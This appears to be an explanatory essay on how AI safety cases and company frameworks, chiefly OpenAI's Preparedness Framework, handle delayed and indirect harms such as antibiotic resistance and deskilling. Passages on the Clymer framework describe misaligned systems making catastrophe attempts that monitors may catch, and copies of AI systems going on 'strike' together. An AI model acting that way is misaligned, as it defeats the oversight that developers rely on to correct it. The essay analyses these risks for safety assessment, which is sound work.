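# Long-delayed but foreseeable harms in safety cases and release decisions for advanced AI

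## What a safety case claims and for how long

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been working out how to write them for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), so that whoever decides on a release can judge an argument as well as test results.

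Suppose a company has built an assistant that gives good medical advice. It passes every test for immediate misuse, including tests of whether it can help anyone make a biological weapon or break into a power station, and testers see no sign of it escaping the company's control. It also recommends antibiotics slightly more often than a careful doctor would, and nearly every one of those recommendations does the patient a little good. But the company expects hundreds of millions of people to use the assistant, and its analysts predict that over decades the extra antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria that kill tens of thousands of people. The analysts can't say who will die, or in which year. Should those deaths count against the release?

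A harm like this is foreseeable because a competent assessor could identify, before release, its type and how it might come about, even if its date and probability remain uncertain. Whether it belongs in the safety case depends first on what the case is meant to show and for what period.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) still refers to four core components.

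The objective is the condition that counts as "safe enough". In the sample case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks that objective into smaller claims that together would imply it. Evidence for the smaller claims includes test results, reports from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave, and forecasts of how far users might improve the model after release. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. A developer who shows only that it followed a checklist has not made a safety case, because the claim has to be about outcomes.

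The scope of a safety case states which system the argument covers, with which safeguards, who has access to it, and for how long the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a case that stays valid for two years. In their sample case, the limit depends on how the system changes. The developer allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding (the software people build around a model to get more out of it), plus a set amount of further training, and must write a new case once either allowance runs out. These limits reflect how long the evidence about the model stays valid, but the sample case has no entry for how long the model's effects last.

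Nobody has settled how to word the objective. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues put specifying the top-level claim first among their open problems. They also say that full and correct safety cases for frontier AI are not yet possible.

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, long before they were applied to AI (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, developers had traditionally assured safety by following rules about product design. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases developed as an alternative. They have since spread to defence, healthcare,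 high-rise buildings and self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Critics in the older industries use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only rubber-stamp a decision.

### What counts as a release, and who decides

A release can be much smaller than a public launch. A company may begin by using a model internally, for instance to automate its own machine-learning research, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) counts as a deployment. It may then give access to a limited group, such as the paper's example of a thousand beta users with a chat window. Public access usually runs through an interface that the company controls, so it can monitor how people use the model and withdraw it. If the company instead publishes the weights, the numbers set in training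 that make up the model, anyone can run a copy and the company cannot withdraw it.

The choice between internal use and worldwide access matters a great deal for the medical assistant. A few thousand employees asking about their sore throats will not cause much antibiotic resistance. A safety case for internal use could therefore reasonably leave out deaths from resistance, but a case for worldwide access would need another reason to leave them out.

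In nuclear power, a regulator must approve the safety case before anyone may build or operate the plant. With frontier AI, the company mostly decides for itself. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute describe three roles: a writer, a red team that looks for flaws in the argument, and a decision-maker. The red team or the decision-maker can send the case back to the writer. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases are most useful at present for decisions inside companies.

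OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. An internal Safety Advisory Group may take part in the review, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might evade human oversight. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a forum post from 2025, Anthropic's policy at the time was to escalate high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind had internal councils that reviewed and approved its response plans.

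Outsiders have recently moved closer to the reviewer's role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements under which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire get access to OpenAI's models, training data and monitoring systems and will publish reports. The article says they will assess alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and the safeguards around the model. Someone else would have to assess a delayed harm such as the spread of antibiotic resistance.

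OpenAI has also begun to ask for safety cases earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that someone from another team must write a dissent against each case, and that every senior reviewer has a veto. The veto covers training runs, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

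### An early framework in six steps

The most detailed early account of how to build an AI safety case is the one by Clymer and colleagues. It dates from March 2024 and is a proposal, with no regulator's authority behind it, but later researchers have leaned on it heavily. Feakins and colleagues trace several of the AI Security Institute's draft cases back to it. The developer works through six steps:

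1. Define the "macrosystem" and the decision. The macrosystem is everything the developer wants to deploy: the models, the ordinary software around them, and the people who, say, review flagged outputs.
2. Specify unacceptable outcomes. "It won't cause a catastrophe" is too vague to test, so the developer replaces it with a list of concrete outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. The rest of the safety case argues that nothing on the list will happen.
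3. Justify the assumptions about the setting that don't depend on how the AI behaves, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights unaided.
4. Split the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to analyse. One copy of the model plus the program that monitors it would do.
5. Assess the risk that a subsystem produces an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Assess the risk that subsystems produce one together.

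Clymer and colleagues offer four kinds of argument for the fifth step. The developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing the outcome (inability), that restrictions would prevent the outcome (control), that the system would behave well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that a credible AI adviser vouches for the system (deference).

They also show how to put numbers on the step. If each of *n* subsystems has an independent probability *p* of causing an unacceptable outcome, the overall risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a thousand subsystems at one in a million each come to about 0.1%. They reject this as too crude, because developers will notice failed attempts and react. Suppose the developer withdraws every system the first time it catches one attempting a catastrophe. Each attempt then succeeds with probability *s*, ends in detection with probability *c*, or fails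 unnoticed, in which case another may follow. If attempts keep coming, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is *s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)²*s* + …, which sums to *s*/(*s* + *c*). With made-up values of 1% for success and 9% for detection, that is 10%. (The formula treats attempts as independent. Clymer and colleagues warn that they aren't, since a system that fails unnoticed may learn from the failure.)

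The unit of this calculation is an attempt. The medical assistant never makes such an attempt, so there is no *s* to estimate and nothing for a monitor to catch.

The claim that all six steps serve has an exact form. Clymer and colleagues require that "the probability that the AI systems cause a catastrophe during a deployment window" come out below an acceptable threshold, "for example, 0.1%". Three further definitions fill this in:

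- A catastrophe is "large-scale devastation of a specified severity", such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.
- The deployment window is the length of time for which the macrosystem "operates in the deployment setting". To extend it, the developer needs a reassessment, much as a plant operator has to renew a licence.
- The macrosystem causes a catastrophe when one happens that "would have been unlikely to occur without the direct involvement of AI systems" belonging to the macrosystem or originating from it.

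They add that these definitions serve their own document and that others might use "safety case" more widely.

The length of the window affects how strict the threshold is. A risk of 0.1% over two years is roughly 0.05% a year, about five thousand times the yearly figure in Buhl and colleagues' sample case, though both figures are only examples and the two events differ somewhat. Risk also accumulates each time the window is renewed. A company that runs 30 consecutive one-year windows, each with an independent risk of 0.1%, carries a total risk of about 3%.

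### Where a delayed harm can drop out

A safety case can fail to cover a delayed harm if the harm is not on its list of unacceptable outcomes, if the harm occurs after the period the case covers, or if the harm falls outside the case's definition of cause.

The antibiotic deaths are numerous enough to count as a catastrophe, but they enter the argument only if someone lists them in the second step, and everything later depends on that step. In an inability argument, for example, the red team takes each listed outcome, works out strategies for causing it, and designs safe substitute tasks to test whether the model could carry them out. The red team develops no strategies or tasks for an unlisted outcome, which is how the assistant could pass every test.

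Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the gap, noting that safety cases may need arguments about "the diffuse effects of widespread use", but they concentrate on dangerous capabilities because company frameworks do. Some companies' criteria go further and explicitly rule out certain delayed harms. Clymer and colleagues illustrate the sixth step with AI systems that misbehave together, for instance by launching simultaneous cyberattacks or going on "strike" in hospitals and power grids. The step also seems the natural place to consider the combined effect of many harmless answers. Copies of the medical assistant could cause harm this way without coordinating, because their effects add up in the bacteria.

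Clymer and colleagues worry about omissions, and suggest that independent experts write a "risk case" against the system for evaluators to read alongside the developer's safety case. The idea comes from an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventor had meant them to replace safety cases altogether. A risk case would include the antibiotic deaths only if the experts writing it thought a harm of that kind was within their brief.

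The phrase "during a deployment window" could mean that only the AI's contribution has to fall inside the window, or that the catastrophe does. Clymer and colleagues take the second reading in their fifth step, where they ask for the probability that a subsystem "achieves an unacceptable outcome during the deployment window". Suppose the company releases the assistant in 2027 and retires it in 2029, and the deaths come around 2055. The 2027 case covers two years in which hardly anyone dies. Any safety case the company writes in 2055 will concern the systems it is running then, which did not breed the bacteria. So no window covers the deaths, however faithfully the company renews its cases.

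The framework already contains a way round this, because an unacceptable outcome can be an early event on the route to a later harm. The theft of model weights is on the list, for example, even though any deaths it led to would come later. The company could likewise list "a rise in antibiotic prescribing above a set level", which would show up within two years if it happened at all. This works only where somebody can name an early sign and measure it.

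Feakins and colleagues object to the window for a different reason. They think it is a mistake to centre the argument on the release decision, since safety cases in older industries run from the first design work through decommissioning. They attribute an aircraft's safety to years of engineering choices rather than to test flights without a crash. Buhl and colleagues also want developers to keep the safety case up to date throughout a system's life. Either practice would give the company more chances to notice and fix the prescribing problem. But both cover only the system's life, and resistant bacteria can persist for decades after the model is retired.

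Even with the deaths on the list and a fifty-year window, the company could say that its assistant did not cause them. The definition from Clymer and colleagues has two conditions, and the first is that the AI systems be directly involved. They don't define "direct", but human choices along the way clearly don't rule it out, because they count misuse by people, such as a terrorist who gets help with a weapon. The medical assistant is harder to place. It took part in every consultation, and in that sense it was directly involved. But a death in 2055 would also depend on the patient who took the pills, the doctor or pharmacist who supplied them, many generations of bacteria, and a hospital that ran out of drugs that worked. An evaluator could therefore conclude either that the assistant was directly involved or that it wasn't.

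The second condition is that the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the AI systems. Doctors overprescribed antibiotics long before chatbots, and if three rival companies offer similar assistants, the bacteria may well become resistant whatever this company does. Each of the four companies could then truthfully say that the deaths were likely without its own product, so under this definition none of them would have caused the deaths.

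## Kinds of delayed and indirect harm

The antibiotic deaths come late, they depend on the choices of many people, and nobody can predict when they will happen. These properties don't always occur together, since a late harm can be quite direct and some very indirect harms arrive within a day. A company that calls the deaths "speculative" combines these properties into one word and has already partly dismissed the deaths.

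### Four properties that can come apart

A harm can be delayed at two stages. The release-to-event delay is the time between a system's release and the event that causes the harm. The event-to-harm delay is the time between that event and the resulting injury or loss. Separately from these delays, the causal chain can be short or long, depending on how many further events and other people's choices lie between the system and the victim. Harms also differ in whether they are foreseeable.

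A few invented cases show each property more or less alone. Suppose a coding assistant leaves a flaw in the software of a hospital's drug pumps, of a type no engineer has yet discovered. The pumps work correctly for ten years, until an unusual input triggers the flaw and patients get overdoses within the hour. Or suppose that, within a week of a model's release, someone uses it to make a virus and infects thousands of people. The virus lies dormant for ten years before it kills, though no known related virus does this.

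A long chain of causes can play out very quickly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, mentions small trading errors that set off automated responses across financial markets, and power station failures that spread through a whole grid. An AI trading program could place a bad order on its first morning. Other firms' programs could then react, lenders could call in loans, and by night a fuel supplier that nobody had connected to the trade could fail to deliver to a hospital. Finally, a harm can be foreseeable and have none of the other properties, as when a chatbot known to get doses wrong tells a user on the day of release to take a fatal amount.

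| Case | Release to event | Event to harm | Causal chain | Foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in drug pumps | Ten years | An hour | Short | No |
| Dormant virus | Days | Ten years | Short | No |
| Trading cascade | Hours | Hours | Long | No |
| Wrong dose | Hours | Hours | Short | Yes |
| Antibiotic resistance | Decades | Days or weeks | Long | Yes |

The pump patients and the virus victims die in the same year, but a safety case with a one-year deployment window could catch the virus and miss the pumps. Nothing happens to the pumps during that window. The infections do happen within it, so the developer can list a pathogen attack as an unacceptable outcome even without knowing how the virus will behave.

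Harms do not always become harder to foresee as the delay grows. Doctors can predict with some confidence that cigarettes sold this year will kill people in the 2050s, while hardly anyone can predict a market crash next month. Chain length is the least exact of the four properties, because an assessor can always split one step into two. A longer chain also doesn't always make a harm less probable, since ten likely steps may together be more probable than two unlikely ones.

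### Small harms that add up

Much of the writing on catastrophic AI risk describes a single event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh calls this decisive existential risk (existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers). She contrasts it with accumulative existential risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses after a trigger it could once have withstood.

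In the decisive case, one AI system starts the trouble, reaches nearly everything, and gets stronger with each step. In the accumulative case, many separate AI systems each do local damage that spreads only along certain connections, and the effects reinforce one another. Each disruption leaves society a little less able to absorb the next.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, criminals have turned insecure household devices into weapons, and people censor themselves because they know they are under surveillance. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments that nobody trusts can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The build-up takes well over a decade, but the harm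 follows the cyberattack within days or weeks.

If a collapse followed several AI releases, it would be hard to say which release caused it. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), Kasirzadeh points out that a family of models could together exceed a threshold for catastrophic risk even though each model stays below it. A safety case written by one company for one system would cover only that system's small share of the risk.

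She answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that disruption spreads, but weaker evidence that the world can't recover, since it largely did. A safety case can leave this dispute open, because an event that kills thousands already counts as a catastrophe under Clymer and colleagues' definition.

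The other objection critics may raise, that nobody can track so many interacting effects, is more awkward for anyone writing a safety case. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real and calls for better monitoring of thresholds and warning signs. But she leaves open where the thresholds lie and which signals would show that society was near one, so even an assessor who accepts her whole argument has no number to put in the case.

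### Gradual loss of human influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower route to harm that needs no trigger. They start by asking why economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want.

Part of the reason is that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The larger part, according to Kulveit and colleagues, is that the systems need people to function. Wages have made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy, educated and reasonably content.

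States and companies have less reason to serve people if AI does most of the work. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies' profits can neglect its citizens with few consequences, and strikers have no leverage over a firm that doesn't need them. AI may also follow existing bad incentives more efficiently than people did. These effects then reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws make replacement easier. Eventually people can no longer control resources or affect decisions, and in the worst case they can't secure food and energy.

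This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. A firm that has people check every decision loses business to one that doesn't. A company can copy an AI system in minutes but needs years to train an expert, and employers face taxes and rules for human workers that don't apply to software. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers more likely to switch to AI.

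Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people grow richer but lose influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs. The relative form fits awkwardly in a safety case because GDP rises, nobody dies, and there is no event from which to measure either delay. A list of unacceptable outcomes that includes only deaths and damage would miss the problem while it was still mild.

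Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both this account and Kasirzadeh's include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He attributes this to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. In practice, he says, people interpret what is happening to them and act on their interpretations. Depositors who believe that a bank is failing can bring it down, whatever the state of its accounts, and people's beliefs about AI could likewise change how it develops.

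The charge is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist, but in their account companies wear the resistance down with money and lobbying. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it. Neither account explains why the opposition should lose every time. But Kulveit and colleagues claim only that the slide is a substantial risk, which leaves room for people to stop it.

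If Jedlička is right, an assessor should give any single slow route to harm a lower probability. But he also thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI will cause serious social conflict. The assessor would have to add the routes to harm through such conflict, some of which could lead to harm sooner.

### Loss of skill, and what researchers can see early

Researchers can already measure one part of the disempowerment argument. If people who rely on AI lose skills or never acquire them, researchers should be able to detect this long before it causes any deaths.

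The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths at the end of 2021. The clinics used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without it, some from the three months before it arrived and the rest from the three months after. The 19 doctors who did them had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

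The doctors may have become less attentive when the tool was off. But the study was observational, and other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found the drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably differed in other ways too. She also notes that the study lacks data on how long the doctors spent looking, which can matter a great deal.

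With the tool switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without any tool a few months earlier. If the only change were that they had grown careless when the tool was off, the rate with the tool on should have been higher than that earlier rate. Either the tool helped much less than it had in trials, or the patients were different.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI tool, while they had it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori is an author of both papers. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they had the tool and 30.0% after its removal. The less experienced doctors did better while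 they had the tool, but showed no significant gain or loss after its removal. The data are still consistent with a fall of about a quarter in the odds that an experienced doctor finds a polyp, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The Norwegian design is better suited to the question, so the Polish result looks like an early warning that a stronger study failed to confirm. Neither study can show what happens over decades. Most of the Polish doctors had trained long before the tool existed, and the important question for the 2050s is how well doctors who have never worked without one will manage. The Polish study also measured missed growths, and any resulting cancers would take years to appear.

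Evidence on learning is closer to that question. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz (InfoQ, 2026). The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without AI, according to a summary of the experiment, *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance.

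Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the gap to the AI. How participants used the assistant also seems to matter. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use it, so the weaker learners may simply have delegated more. A single quiz also can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month on the job or fallen further behind over a career.

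In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and their earlier scores with AI had overstated their own ability. A hospital that monitored only how well its doctors performed with AI could therefore see excellent results while the doctors' own ability declined.

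Some of the damage may depend on what people later have to do without AI help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Programmers whose practice records showed a pattern that may indicate substituting AI for practice tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to the rosters of two major contests. The study suggests that contests without AI select people who use it to practise more effectively. The study covers years rather than an afternoon, but its finding is a correlation in an unusual group.

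*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Experiments can measure whether people learn, but only in small groups, and companies' usage data cover millions of people but don't record what they learn. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding skills at scale.

Emotional reliance raises a similar problem. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to one of three kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, after adjusting for their starting scores.

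The researchers did not assign the amount of use, however, so people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but there was no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't say whether the chatbot had anything to do with it. Even "heavy" use was modest, since the average was just over five minutes a day and the highest about 28. The voice versions looked better than text at first, but the advantage shrank among people who used them longer each day, which is a reason for caution in extrapolating from short trials. Nobody knows whether dependence would keep growing after four weeks, level off or fade with the novelty.

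### An illustrative release

This hypothetical example uses fixed numbers to show the effect of a deployment window. A company wants to release an AI system that diagnoses hospital patients, and its analysts identify two ways it could kill people.

Route A is prompt. There is a 0.1% chance that, in the first year, a fault leads hospitals to give wrong treatments that kill 1,000 people before anyone notices. Route B takes thirty years and five steps:

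1. Hospitals come to rely on the system for most diagnoses.
2. Medical schools stop teaching students to diagnose without it.
3. The doctors who learned the older way retire.
4. In year 30, the system fails in many hospitals at once.
5. The hospitals can't repair or replace it in time.

The analysts put the chance of all five at 2%, and the resulting deaths at 10,000. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability:

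- Route A: 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 expected death.
- Route B: 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 expected deaths.

The company writes a safety case for a one-year window and counts only the harms that occur in that year. The case therefore includes route A but not route B, and covers 1 of the 201 expected deaths, or about 0.5%. Reviewers might argue at length over whether route A is just above or just below Clymer and colleagues' example threshold of 0.1%. They would never discuss route B, which is twenty times as likely as that threshold allows.

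Renewal seems to offer a remedy, since the company must write a new case every year, including eventually one for year 30. The table shows what the company counts in each case, using the analysts' original estimates.

| Safety case for | Expected deaths counted | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | Omitted |
| Each of years 2 to 29 | 0 | Omitted |
| Year 30 | 200 | Included |

A case written at time *s* for a window of length *w* counts harms between *s* and *s* + *w*, so only cases written at *T* − *w* or later can count a harm at time *T*. With a one-year window, the company gets at most one year's notice of route B. With a ten-year window, renewed every ten years, the case would first include route B at the start of year 21, when many of the older doctors might still be working.

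By year 30 the original estimate is also out of date. If the first three steps have happened, the chance of the last two is higher than 2%, because the 2% allowed for the earlier steps never happening. If the reviewers refused to renew, they would take the system away from hospitals where nobody can diagnose without it, which is very close to step four.

The company could use the broader reading of the window and count whatever harm each year's operation contributes to, even if the deaths come later. If route B's expected deaths are divided evenly over thirty years, they come to about 6.7 a year, still more than route A's. But an even division is hard to defend, because doctors would lose very little skill if their hospitals used the system for only one year. The first case could therefore reasonably assign almost no harm to route B, and the second year looks just as harmless when taken alone.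 The danger comes from thirty consecutive years of use, a period that no case covers.

Listing an early sign would help, as it could with antibiotic prescribing. The company could test a sample of doctors every year without the system and treat a fall in their accuracy as an unacceptable outcome. The tests would have to be large, since 1,443 colonoscopies were too few to distinguish a drop of 2 points from one of 10. The company would also have to keep the scores from the year of release and compare every later year with those. If it checked only for a one-point fall since the last renewal, it would miss a decline of half a point a year, which would leave the doctors 15 points worse after thirty years.

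## How company frameworks and AI laws treat delayed harm

The hospital company would test its doctors every year only if the loss of their skill counted against the system, either by the company's own decision or because a law required it. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which list the risks they test for and the safeguards they promise. OpenAI's framework has an explicit rule about the timing of harm, and its treatment of delayed harm depends largely on how that rule is read.

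### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its Tracked Categories, the capabilities OpenAI watches most closely, are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in any of these, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deployment, and if it reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

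These thresholds can lead a company to pause work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on an upcoming model, Astra, because it might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Risks outside the tracked categories have no such threshold.

OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

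1. Plausible: an assessor can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capability that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would be as large as the definition above requires.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools (such as those available in 2021) at that scale, by that threat actor or for that cost.
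5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome is "realized", either people feel its severe harms immediately, or those harms are bound to follow because nobody has a feasible way to remedy them.

OpenAI drew partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework for these criteria. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary OpenAI published the same day, describes capabilities that meet them as priorities to prepare for in advance. This suggests that the fifth criterion is there because a company can't respond to a harm after the fact if people are already dying or if no response would help.

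### What the fifth criterion leaves out

OpenAI's "instantaneous" criterion concerns how quickly harm is felt once the outcome occurs, and it sets no limit on how long after release that can be. The harms from the drug pumps and the hospital diagnosis system therefore both meet it. The flaw in the pumps lies unnoticed for ten years and then kills patients within the hour. The diagnosis system takes thirty years to fail, but patients start dying as soon as it does.

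A harm can also qualify after a long event-to-harm delay, provided nobody can remedy it. The dormant virus would qualify if doctors had no feasible way to save the people infected with it. A harm is excluded only if it is both slow to be felt after the outcome and possible to remedy.

This test is hard to apply because OpenAI doesn't define "outcome", so two assessors who agree on every fact can reach opposite answers. One could say that the outcome of releasing the medical assistant is a rise in antibiotic prescribing. That rise causes no severe harm at once, and doctors could go back to prescribing less, so the risk fails the test. The other could say that the outcome is the spread of bacteria that no available drug can kill. Patients then begin to die within days or weeks, so the risk passes.

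"Feasible" has a similar problem, because what is feasible changes over time. When medical schools first stop teaching students to diagnose without the system, they could easily start again. Once the older doctors have retired, training replacements would take years, and by year 30 it is too late for the patients in the wards. The commitment date, the last date on which feasible measures can still prevent the harm, falls somewhere in between. An assessor will call the harm remediable if they place the outcome before that date, but not if they place it at the failure in year 30.

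People may also fail to use a remedy that is cheap and well understood, because no one is responsible for it or because it would cost somebody money. Read literally, the fifth criterion leaves out a slow harm of this sort because feasible measures exist, even though people would still die from it.

### How delayed harms fail the other criteria

The fifth criterion has the most striking wording, but some of the others are harder for the medical assistant's harm to meet. The harm is severe enough, since tens of thousands of deaths qualify, and it is plausible, because it is easy to describe how extra prescriptions lead to resistant bacteria.

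Measurability is the first real obstacle, because OpenAI wants tests of capability. Its example is a set of tests for bioweapons, which check whether a model can supply sensitive information at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent. The danger from the assistant lies in a slight tendency to overprescribe antibiotics, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users. Its ability to recommend them is not dangerous, and doctors have it too. A company could measure the tendency quite easily by giving the assistant a few thousand case histories and comparing its prescriptions with those of careful doctors. But that would test the model's usual behavior, and OpenAI's thresholds are based on capability.

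The safeguards have the same emphasis. OpenAI considers two of the main ways a severe harm could happen: a malicious user exploits the model, or a misaligned model causes the harm by itself. The developer can argue, for instance, that the model refuses dangerous requests or that monitors catch abusers in time. Such arguments don't cover harm that arises when patients want to get better and an assistant is trying to help them.

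Whether the deaths are "net new" is debatable. Doctors bred resistant bacteria long before AI, which counts against calling them new, but the company could reply that it expects deaths on a scale that earlier tools would not have caused. The phrase "by that threat actor" fits a terrorist better than a population of patients.

Comparing each model with 2021 does make slow harms easier to detect, because the date stays fixed. If a company compared each model only with the one before, it could find a negligible change every time even as the changes added up, as the hospital could if it compared its doctors only with the year before.

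OpenAI's rule on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what would exist without it, uses a baseline that changes with other developers' releases. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that category. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".

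These are real constraints, but the last is weak against harms that add up across companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four companies relax their safeguards and each adds half a percentage point to the chance of some disaster. Each might honestly judge that its own half point isn't meaningful, but together they add about two points. That is twenty times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable threshold for a whole deployment window.

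The severity criterion can give more weight to a delayed harm than to a prompt one. In the illustrative release, the prompt fault kills 1,000 people, which arguably falls short of "thousands", while the failure in year 30 kills 10,000. If OpenAI applied only this criterion, it would consider the later failure and ignore the prompt fault, whereas a one-year safety case would cover only the prompt fault.

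### Indirect harms that OpenAI already tracks

OpenAI's list includes AI self-improvement, whose harms also depend on many later events. This makes it hard for a company to argue that it can't be expected to assess such harms.

OpenAI tracks whether its models can speed up AI research, even though the speedup itself doesn't hurt anyone and any deaths would come through some later model, by a route nobody can yet describe. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than its oversight can identify and control them, to the point where people might lose control of the AI system itself. It calls the risk "potentially irremediable" and says the consequences could be "hard-to-predict".

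It does so by tracking an early stage of the chain. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on safety research and security by the High stage "to avoid later risks". This is the same method as listing a rise in antibiotic prescribing as an unacceptable outcome, but in this case a leading company has adopted it.

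The two cases differ. OpenAI can observe research speed in its own offices, and the feared acceleration could take months rather than decades. Those are good reasons to expect the measurement to work better for self-improvement, but they are irrelevant to whether a safety assessment should include indirect harms at all.

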